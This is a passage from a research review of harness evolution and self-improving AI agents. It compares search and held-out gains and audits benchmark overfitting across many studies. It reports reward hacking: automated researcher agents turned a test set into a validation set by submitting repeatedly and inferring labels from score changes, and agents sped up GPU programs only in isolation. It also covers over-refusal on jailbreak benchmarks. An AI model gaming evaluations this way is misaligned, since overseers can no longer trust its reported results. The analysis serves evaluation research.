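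Some of the ALFWorld advice would also be sensible in a real kitchen. SkillOpt's instructions are to check countertops, dining tables, sinks and fridges for food before searching cabinets and drawers, and the audit marked this as overfitting. A reviewer with a broader idea of the task might keep the advice and report a smaller O. Zhu and colleagues propose a test: a harness may use any information that solving the task requires, but should not depend on incidental details of how one benchmark presents the task. The LiveMath option clearly fails this test, but the kitchen advice is harder to judge.

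The contrast is clearer within a single harness, the one evolved for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified. It warns the model when a command has not changed any file, which would help with almost any programming task. It also warns that a patch is too large if it adds 12 or more lines or deletes 8 or more. The search derived these limits from its own tasks, which came from a pool of bugs that take less than an hour to fix. Disabling the size rule showed that it alone accounts for the whole 23% that counts as overfitting.

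O is a lower bound because the audit can disable only the shortcuts it detects and can separate from the rest of the code. Any other shortcuts stay in H₂ and count towards G, which makes G an upper bound on the general improvement. Both bounds assume that the reviewers labelled the disabled mechanisms correctly and matched the computation fairly. In AHE's run on CREATE, the evolved harness averaged 2.46 calls per question, but the comparison gave the original harness three attempts. This slightly favours the original, so the reported T of 75% may be too high and G too low.

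In two of the SWE-bench settings, G far exceeded the real improvement. Evolved harnesses for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search set, and the audit found no shortcuts or extra computation, so G was 100% in both. On the 50 held-out tasks, both harnesses did worse than the original.

Luck probably explains much of this. A lucky score cannot be disabled like a mechanism in the code, so it is counted in G. The 8.3-point gain is a net gain of four tasks out of 48. Even if the new harness had fixed four tasks and broken none, a fair coin deciding each change would give the same result one time in 16. The harness was also the best of many candidates on those same tasks, and the significance test does not correct for this winner's curse. In contrast, the harness for Qwen3-30B gained 33.3 points with a G of 94%, and it also helped on held-out tasks. Its gain came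 mainly from detecting when the agent's commands were in a format the system could not read.

The split therefore complements a held-out test but can't replace it. In 13 of the 15 settings outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain, and in 8 it was less than half as large. A held-out test catches lucky scores and fixes for single tasks, but it misses shortcuts that every task in the benchmark shares, which the audit can catch.

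### More frequent success and new successes

Giving the original and optimised harnesses many attempts at each task makes the effect of extra computation easier to see. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran both up to 128 times per task. They measured the success rate of a single attempt and pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. A harness that makes the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve raises single-attempt success much more than pass@k, while one that lets the model solve new tasks should raise both.

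On 100 Chinese criminal cases from LawBench, where the model has to name the charges, the optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy from 18.9% to 44.0%. That was 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, a model six times as large, scored with the original harness. With 64 attempts at each case, the share of cases the smaller model solved at least once rose only from 53% to 56%, while the larger model reached 60%. The optimised harness solved seven new cases but lost four that the original had sometimes solved. Of the 25 points gained on single attempts, 21 came from cases that both harnesses could solve.

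This kind of improvement is still useful, particularly where no one can tell which of 64 answers is right. But a user who can easily check answers could have got most of the successes by rerunning the original harness.

Other changes cannot be replaced by more attempts with the original harness. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and one is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The optimised harness used a general technique, searching for the name that its first search had turned up. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

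### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

In their study of how to evaluate harness evolution, Wang and colleagues asked whether a loop beats using the same computation on the tasks directly. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Every method started from the same minimal harness, whose only tool ran commands, and had five attempts per task.

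Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts, and sequential refinement revises one attempt four times. Harness evolution (a version of AHE) updates a single harness, shared by all the tasks, after each round. Wang and colleagues use the name harness scaling for a method that revises the harness separately for each task. In all four methods, the model had to judge its own work unless unit tests were available to show which attempts had succeeded.

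| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

These are averages over the three models and two runs. Harness evolution came last of the four methods both times, and without unit tests it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. Five attempts with successive evolved harnesses solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the original harness. With unit tests to guide the search, the best evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original, so most of the increase to 79.0% came from making several attempts.

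Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.6 and a budget of ten. This time, harness scaling narrowly beat sequential refinement when unit tests were available (94.4% against 93.1%), while harness evolution still trailed at 86.5%.

The comparison favours sampling in one respect, because the unit tests are used to pick out any successful attempt, and someone with a new task usually has no such tests. Sampling also requires five attempts on every future task, while a good harness would have to be found only once and could then help with thousands of tasks. That advantage depends on whether the evolved harness works on tasks outside the search, which Wang and colleagues tested separately.

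On the 34 tasks held out for the final measurement, Opus 4.6 improved from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% both before and after. With double the budget, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points instead of gaining 1.2.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. If the two harnesses gave different results on a fifth of the attempts, the measured average difference would typically be off by about three points. But a large reusable improvement is very unlikely.

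The edits help to explain the result. Some gave sensible general advice, such as checking the task's constraints before finishing, but many of the edits in harness scaling recorded the solution to one task, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. Wang and colleagues note that a competent agent could often rediscover such facts within a single attempt, so storing them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success.

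They also suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, since strong models already do well on it with one basic tool. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found no gain, even on the search tasks, when Claude Opus 4.8 evolved its own harness with AHE on SWE-bench Verified. Their large gains on that benchmark came from weaker Qwen models with Opus 4.8 as the proposer.

### A skill that extra attempts could not match

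The result from Terminal-Bench does not hold for every benchmark. Liu and colleagues also compared the GPT-5.5 skills from the validation study above with extra attempts at each test task. One comparison counted a task as solved if any of several independent attempts succeeded, which favours sampling. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the repeated attempts came within 0.43 points of the evolved skill, but on SpreadsheetBench they were 30.96 points behind.

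The skill had raised GPT-5.5's SpreadsheetBench test score from 50.2% to 85.8%, so extra attempts recovered only a small part of the gain. This is expected when the original agent makes the same mistake on every attempt. The gain was 35.5 points in tests that reworded the tasks, added distracting material or changed the required output, and 28.1 points on transfer tasks that included new spreadsheets. A shortcut tied to the benchmark's format would probably have lost much more, so these results are good evidence of a reusable change, at least for work with spreadsheets.

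### Large gains on long games

Wang and colleagues got their best results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games that take hundreds or thousands of moves. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, the comparison was with the same agent using a fixed harness and the same limit of 2,000 actions. Revising the harness during play raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80% for each. The gains were spread across most of the games, with scores rising in 19 for Opus and 18 for Terra.

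The agents used the editable harness mostly to run small programs they wrote during play. In the game tr87, Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions, because better notes could not correct a misread symbol. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Opus wrote a search program that solved the last level in 20 actions, compared with 133 when it could revise only its notes and 159 for people.

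Part of the gain may therefore come simply from being able to run programs on the screen image, which the notes-only version could not do. Testing a fixed harness with a general programming tool would show how much of the benefit comes from revising the harness. Memory alone accounts for 16.0 of Opus's 34.2 points but only 4.8 of Terra's 17.1.

The other benchmark was a group of five games from EdgeBench, in which the agent writes a program to play a game such as NetHack or to run a theme park. Here both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent changing the harness. Periodic revision raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, or about 11% on average. The gains were less consistent than on ARC-AGI-3, with Opus doing slightly worse on one of the five games and GPT-5.4 on two. Each score is an average of only two runs.

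All these results show adaptation to one task. Wang and colleagues revised a separate harness for each game and scored it on that same game, since they wanted the best result on each one. *SelfImprove-Bench*, by Xu and colleagues, defines such a gain as task fitting until it also appears on other instances. The gain is still useful to someone who cares about that game, and it is more than a memorised answer, because the agent reused its tools at later levels. Opus called each tool it wrote about 12 times on average, which helps to explain why writing tools helped in long games. But Terra wrote roughly one tool for each layout in tr87, with names such as "level3_parse" and "level5_probe". Wang and colleagues did not run a graded transfer test to see whether a harness from one game helps in another.

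## How far gains carry to harder, different and unrelated tasks

Xu and colleagues used SelfImprove-Bench to test how well gains persist at each step of transfer. The benchmark has three pairs of games, and each pair relies mainly on one ability. Farm (growing crops for profit) and Combat (a card game with a chain of fights) rely on planning. Hero (working out hidden rules from examples) and Sweepmine (a form of Minesweeper) rely on reasoning. MC (collecting resources in Minecraft) and Astray (a maze) rely on exploration.

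The agent plays a series of instances of one game and revises its harness after each. Xu and colleagues compared three methods on six games, which gives 18 comparisons at most levels of the benchmark. ACE adds advice to a written playbook, while AHE and HyperAgents (from *Hyperagents*) can also change the agent's code.

| Level | What the agent plays | Comparisons in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
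| G0 | The same instance again | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances at the training difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game that relies on the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that relies on a different ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Scores fell in 8 of 18 replays but in only 2 of 18 tests on new instances, even though a replay should be the easiest test. The two levels use different starting points. A replay compares the agent with its version from just before it first encountered that instance. That version may already have been through many rounds of changes, and the comparison leaves out their effects. The other levels compare the final agent with the original one. Still, a fall on replay means that an agent did worse on an instance after it had a chance to learn from it. Some of the falls may be due to chance, because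 they are small and the published results have no error bars.

### Why a small gap makes the index unstable

Xu and colleagues report each result as a Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), the share of the gap to a reference score that the agent has closed:

HCI = (s_a − s_b) / (s_r − s_b).

Here s_b is the average score before the changes, s_a the average score after them and s_r the reference score. If the agent starts close to the reference, the denominator is tiny, and a small change in the score produces a huge index.

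| Method and test | Before | After | Change | Gap to reference | HCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, Sweepmine, replay | 0.239 | 0.193 | −0.046 | 0.761 | −6.0% |
| AHE, Farm, new instances | 1.105 | 1.080 | −0.025 | 0.074 | −33.8% |
| AHE, MC, replay | 0.903 | 0.728 | −0.175 | 0.097 | −179.4% |
| AHE, MC, harder instances | 1.000 | 0.600 | −0.400 | 0 | undefined |

AHE's score fell about half as much on Farm as ACE's did on Sweepmine, but its index is more than five times as bad. An error of 0.01 in the final score would move the index by 1.3 points on Sweepmine and 13.5 points on Farm. The largest fall, from 1.000 to 0.600, has no index because the agent started at the reference score, so there was no gap to close.

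Scores in Farm can exceed 1 because they are measured against the profit of a plan found by a simple search, which a better plan can beat. The published indices imply reference scores of 1.179 for new instances of Farm and 1.433 for new instances of Combat, which are exactly HyperAgents' final scores. Its HCI of 100% in both games therefore means that it did best among the methods tested, not that it reached an independent standard. The raw scores are a safer guide to all these results.

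### Harder instances

On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at the training difficulty (1.179 against 1.080) but behind it on harder instances (0.942 against 1.069). This reversal is weak evidence of what either method learned, because AHE's harness already scored 1.073 on the harder instances before any changes, while HyperAgents' scored only 0.857. HyperAgents then gained 0.085 and AHE lost 0.004, so the loop narrowed AHE's lead.

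In Combat, the gains were larger on harder instances than on ordinary ones at the training difficulty. HyperAgents rose from 0.597 to 1.433 on ordinary instances and from 0.233 to 1.314 on harder ones, and AHE's results were similar. Both methods had produced a program that searches for the combat plan leaving the player with the most health. Harder instances have more fights and stronger cards, but the rules are the same, so the program still works. ACE can only add written advice, which in this case was to compare plans by remaining health. It gained just 0.059 on ordinary instances and 0.158 on harder ones.

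### From one game to another

Transfer between the two reasoning games worked in only one direction. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but slightly worse on Hero after practising on Sweepmine.

| Method | Sweepmine score after practice on Hero | Hero score after practice on Sweepmine |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.134 → 0.234 | 0.094 → 0.067 |
| AHE | 0.150 → 0.318 | 0.097 → 0.077 |
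| HyperAgents | 0.086 → 0.264 | 0.100 → 0.085 |

Practising on Hero raised AHE's score from 0.097 to 0.526, so there was something useful to learn that practice on Sweepmine did not provide. The difficulty of improving at Hero may still be part of the reason for the weak transfer, since HyperAgents fell from 0.100 to 0.085 after practising on Hero itself, and ACE gained only 0.060.

HyperAgents reports a stranger result for transfer from Hero to Sweepmine. Practice on Hero made the agent worse at Hero but raised its Sweepmine score to 0.264, while practice on Sweepmine itself raised it only to 0.205. Either the changes contained something general that Hero does not reward, or scores vary a lot from run to run. Repeated runs would be needed to tell which.

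Something similar happened between the planning games, where HyperAgents scored 1.191 on Farm after practising on Combat, slightly above the 1.179 it scored after practising on Farm itself. AHE's Farm score fell after practice on Combat. Between games that test different abilities, HyperAgents improved in five of eight directions, and in three of those five it beat direct practice on the target game. In two of those three, the target was Hero, where direct practice was easier to beat because it had lowered the score.

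These transfers are surprising because most of the changes looked specific to one game. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify the 915 changes that remained in the final agents, and it labelled about 80% task-specific. The labels also predict transfer poorly. HyperAgents had the largest share of broader changes (36.5%, against 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE), yet it improved on the paired game in only two of six cases, while ACE improved in four and AHE in three. All 40 changes that ACE kept from Combat were labelled task-specific, but its result on Farm rose from 0.997 to 1.123 with them.

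Mislabelling is unlikely to be the main explanation. People who reviewed 100 of the changes agreed with 88% of the scope labels, although they could see the model's answer before giving their own. A better explanation may be that the label describes where a rule is meant to apply, but the agent can learn a wider habit from it. For example, an agent that reads advice to compare whole combat plans by remaining health may start to compare whole farming plans too. Xu and colleagues did not test this, for instance by removing single rules and measuring the transfer again.

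### Practice on one instance or many

Varied training made a large difference in Combat. Xu and colleagues ran HyperAgents on four training schedules, one of which repeated a single instance throughout. The table also includes the original agent's scores from the main experiment.

| Training schedule | Combat, ordinary | Combat, harder | Hero, ordinary | Hero, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 0.597 | 0.233 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
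| One fixed instance | 0.772 | 0.507 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| Random instances, medium difficulty | 1.433 | 1.314 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Random instances, mixed difficulty | 1.388 | 1.195 | 0.145 | 0.037 |
| Random instances, increasing difficulty | 1.332 | 1.080 | 0.152 | 0.024 |

On ordinary Combat instances, practice on one instance produced about a fifth of the gain that came from practice on random instances of the same difficulty. On harder Combat instances it produced a quarter, so it did teach the agent something general. On ordinary Hero instances, practice on one instance led to a slightly higher score than practice on random instances, but only because it left the score unchanged while random practice lowered it.

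The agent did worse on the harder instances of both games after either schedule that included harder instances than after practising on medium difficulty alone. Some of the harder instances may be too hard for the agent to learn much from, but each schedule was run only once, so the smaller differences could also be chance.

### Gains outside games

Ordinary work also contains reusable procedures, but current methods do not reliably find and apply them. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on web research, algorithm problems, software repair and office work. The researchers identified which tasks share a procedure, such as a search strategy or a debugging routine, and made sure that each of the 267 test tasks shared at least one with a training task. Skills that the researchers prepared raised test scores in all four fields, but none of the three automatic methods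 gave a gain in every setting. The researchers also chose which of these skills each task received, so the automatic methods may have failed at writing good procedures or at matching them to new tasks.

A gain can also disappear if the loop keeps running. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that frequent harness updates may fail to improve held-out performance, and that a useful intermediate version may later collapse.

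### A gain in one ability and a loss in another

An agent can improve at the work it has been told to focus on and get worse at other work. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan et al., 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with a very simple harness, ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve itself. The model could edit its harness, train its own weights or both, and each new version carried out the next round. In some runs, the agent was told only to become more capable. In others, it was told which ability to improve (reasoning, knowledge or tool use), but no benchmark was named. In the rest, it knew the target benchmark and could request its score.

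Every goal included an instruction to preserve the agent's other abilities. But the system accepted any new version that ran properly, whatever its score, so only the agent's own tests could stop a harmful change.

| Goal | GPQA (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| General | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
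| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Work with tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| The benchmark itself, with feedback (separate runs) | – | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

The knowledge run had the clearest trade-off, gaining 6.0 points on SimpleQA but losing 12.2 on GPQA and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench. The agent first edited its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Retraining may have caused the losses, since it changes the model's behaviour on every kind of task, but the published intermediate scores cover only SimpleQA, so we can't tell which step was responsible.

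The run with the general goal also lost ability, falling 4.8 points on SimpleQA. The run that focused on tools improved on three of four benchmarks and gained 16.7 points on AIME, while the run that focused on reasoning gained nothing on AIME. Even with feedback and SimpleQA as its stated target, the agent ended 16.4 points below its starting score on that benchmark.

Several of the smaller changes could be luck. AIME has only 30 problems, with three attempts at each, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 7.5 points from random variation in the answers alone. The Terminal-Bench gain in the run that focused on tools is two tasks out of 89. The large changes on GPQA and SimpleQA are well beyond this kind of noise, but each goal had only one run, so it is unclear whether a second would produce the same pattern.

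Scores also fell when Qu and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, change the Qwen system instead of having Qwen improve itself. Including the earlier runs, twelve had no benchmark feedback, and at least one of the four scores fell in each. Sol lowered the GPQA score in all four of its runs. These results don't fairly compare the models' ability, because Sol and Astra stopped early. Sol used just over one of the thirty available hours and Astra between four and seven, whereas Qwen used at least 25 when it improved itself.

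### Methods found by automated researchers

A loop can also produce a research method, which generalises if it works on other data and other models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

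The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of roughly $18,000.

The 0.97 was measured on test questions whose labels the agents were never given. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others changed their answer to a single question, submitted again and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Capping submissions stopped these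 tactics only when the cap was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

A test on new datasets is therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging mathematics answers and computer code, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

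Wen and colleagues tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and data, and the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method they tried was one of the better ones, with a PGR of 0.78, but the best had reached 0.97. It relies on the untrained model clearly preferring one answer to the other, and on the production data the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. They tried only this method, so it is unknown how the best one would have done.

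The agents also found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were more often correct. Like the LiveMath shortcut, such tricks also worked on held-out questions, in this case the harder problems set aside to test generalisation. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several datasets during the search and that the final test use new ones.

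### One benchmark or several

Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed this advice in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero.

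The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved a held-out benchmark. Retraining models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large preserved the gains. The gains also mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates new scenarios and talks to the trained model.

When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. One team tried to make a model resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team worked on, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the three measures it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero. A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything. On two of the three jailbreak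 benchmarks, the methods that refused too many harmless requests scored far higher than the rest, but a separate check rejected them.

Checks of this kind catch only large losses. The agents' methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method still passed, because with 200 test prompts the check rejects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but a fall in all ten suggests a real loss of ability.

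The highest benchmark scores also brought little extra safety. For two behaviours, the researchers tested methods from different parts of the ranking with the Petri audit, which rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the untrained model's rating was 8.7, and a mid-ranked method lowered it to 2.5 and the top method to 2.1. For deception, the top method did no better than a mid-ranked one (5.7 against 5.4, from a starting rating of 7.5). The researchers audited only four methods for each behaviour, so they could have missed small further gains near the top of the ranking.

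## Loop designs that favour general changes

To keep a loop from overfitting to a single benchmark, a designer can use several benchmarks, hide some scores, give every candidate the same budget, or restrict which edits the loop may keep. Three systems from 2026 (AIDE², RRSI and SelfSearch) make these choices differently, and all three raised scores on benchmarks their loops never used.

### How AIDE² grades its candidates

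AIDE², from the company Weco AI, improves an agent that carries out AI research tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent receives working code and a metric, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the inner agent's earlier versions and their grades, and writes a new version. A version's grade is its average private score over all the tasks, and the loop promotes any version that beats the best grade so far.

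Grading on private scores discourages rewrites that only make the agent better at fitting public data. If a new version optimises harder for public scores and submits solutions that did well on them by chance, its grade doesn't rise.

The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. This mix works against tricks that suit only one family, because they raise only some of the scores in the average and may lower the others.

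The fixed budget covers both model calls and code execution, so a rewrite can't score higher by spending more on each task, as some of the evolved harnesses on CREATE did.

These safeguards have a gap, because the private data is hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent reads the private grades and uses them to propose new versions, so the private data is a search set for the outer loop. AIDE² also promotes a new version on any lead, without a statistical test, so its best grade is probably somewhat inflated by luck.

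### Eight days and seven promotions

The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, counting the original. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new versions, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did the tasks. The loop promoted a new version seven times, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

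The original agent always builds on its highest-scoring attempt, while the final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and regularly tries a new strategy on its best solution. The final agent also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary. Its typical prompt was 7 times shorter on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, which leaves more of the budget for more attempts.

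None of this depends on a particular task, but at least one other change does. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. Still, repairing one task's scoring can raise the grade without making the agent better at anything else, and nobody measured how much of the rise came from this repair.

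### Results outside the selection tasks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of Kaggle competitions and FML-Bench of research codebases. On WeatherBench 2, each agent had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives each average with its standard error.

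| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Built by Weco's engineers | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the original on all four benchmarks, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. The FML-Bench result is especially useful because FML-Bench limits the number of steps rather than the cost, so the final agent's shorter prompts could not give it extra attempts. Its attempts must therefore have been better on average. A small part of the gain may come from reliability, since 5 of the original agent's 54 runs ended early when its prompts exceeded the model's context window.

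The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of improvements in all three runs, while the original and the human-built agent each came close in at most one. The loop therefore seems to have made the agents much more reliable at finding a good solution, rather than able to find one for the first time.

The final agent and the human-built agent are also closer than the averages suggest. They score almost the same on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The final agent's clearest win is on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down original. The loop made two more promotions between steps 47 and 85, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved.

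The final agent's gains transferred to other models more strongly on ALE-Bench than on MLE-Bench. Srikanth and colleagues tested the original and final agents with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, using a larger budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, more than the original agent scored with the much more expensive Fable 5 (1796). Part of the ALE-Bench gain at this budget comes from avoiding failures, because 48 of the original agent's runs hit the context limit. On MLE-Bench, the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference between the two agents was within one standard error.

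### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended work. Srikanth and colleagues looked for it in speeding up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task absent from the selection set. The agent saw how fast each program ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured its speed when used to train a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speedup during training.

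The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 39% (15) at step 47 and 32% (12) at step 85. The human-built agent also had 15, so the final agent's lead over it could easily be chance. The measure also counts honest failures, such as a program that happens to suit only the test input, and an agent that speeds up fewer programs would score better on it.

A plausible cause is that the final agent states in every prompt for code that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable, but nobody tested this by removing the instruction. Another new safeguard, a rule against picking lucky high scores, can't be the cause, because replaying the runs showed it never changed which solution the agent chose.

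All these outside tests used agents from the main run. Two repeats of the run made only two and four promotions, and Srikanth and colleagues did not test the resulting agents elsewhere. Weco also built the system, chose the tests and supplied the human-built agent for comparison. Weco did test that human-built agent on an outside benchmark, FML-Bench, where it scored above six other research agents. However, the leading scores were close, and the comparison left out the agent that the benchmark's creators introduced.

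### Do private scores and varied tasks cause the transfer?

AIDE² has no comparison runs that promote on public scores, use only one family of tasks or lift the budget. The closest evidence on the effect of promoting on private scores comes from the rejected versions. About a quarter of the graded ones had beaten the current best on public scores but not on private ones. A loop that used public scores might have promoted many of these. Some may have been good changes with unlucky private scores, so rejecting them may not always have prevented a mistake.

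*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) isolates part of the effect with a similar agent, built at Meta, that searches for solutions to Kaggle competitions. In one condition, the agent chose its own validation data and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every solution on one fixed dataset whose labels the agent never saw.

| Average percentile among human competitors | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
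|---|---|---|
| Agent reports its own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate scoring on fixed, hidden labels | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agent kept improving with separate scoring, but two more days of search produced no improvement without it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also held back a third set of data for choosing the final solution, but choosing on the search set worked almost as well. They conclude that the main problem was not memorised data but unreliable scores, caused by things like lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect results. Their comparison changes the fixed data, the hidden labels and the separate scoring together, so it doesn't show how much secrecy alone contributes. It also concerns the search for a solution to one competition, which corresponds to AIDE²'s inner loop and not to its promotions.

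*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on task variety. It uses a generator that can produce billions of research tasks, such as designing a loss function for an image classifier. In each run, one model revised a research agent's prompt 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks, so only the variety of tasks changed between runs.

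The researchers compared the resulting agents using Elo ratings, which turn head-to-head results into a single scale. On new tasks from familiar fields, the rating rose from 965 with one tuning task to 1067 with thirty, a gap that means winning about 64% of comparisons. On fields not used in tuning, it rose from 983 to 1024, or about 56% of comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap. Prompts tuned on few tasks focused on the details of those tasks, while prompts tuned on thirty gave broader advice about research. Variety therefore helped clearly within familiar fields and perhaps a little beyond them. The tuning changed only the wording of a prompt, whereas AIDE² rewrites the whole agent.

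### RRSI: limits on proposing and keeping changes

In machine learning, regularisation means adding constraints that make a model less likely to fit noise. *RRSI* (regularised recursive self-improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harness evolution. It allows edits to any part of the harness, but limits how the loop proposes changes and which ones it keeps.

Each proposed candidate may contain at most three or four separate edits at the start and only one by the end, which makes it easier to see what each edit did. The proposer receives a record of earlier edits and their results, so it need not retry ideas that failed. If the score has stalled for three rounds, part of the next round goes to components the search has not yet changed. The proposer is also told which components have brought no recent gain, so that it can delete them.

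On the selection side, a language model first reads each edit and rejects any that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The loop then compares the score with a noise band, which it estimates beforehand by running the unchanged harness several times. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this band. If its gain over the current harness exceeds the band, its extra cost must satisfy

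ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

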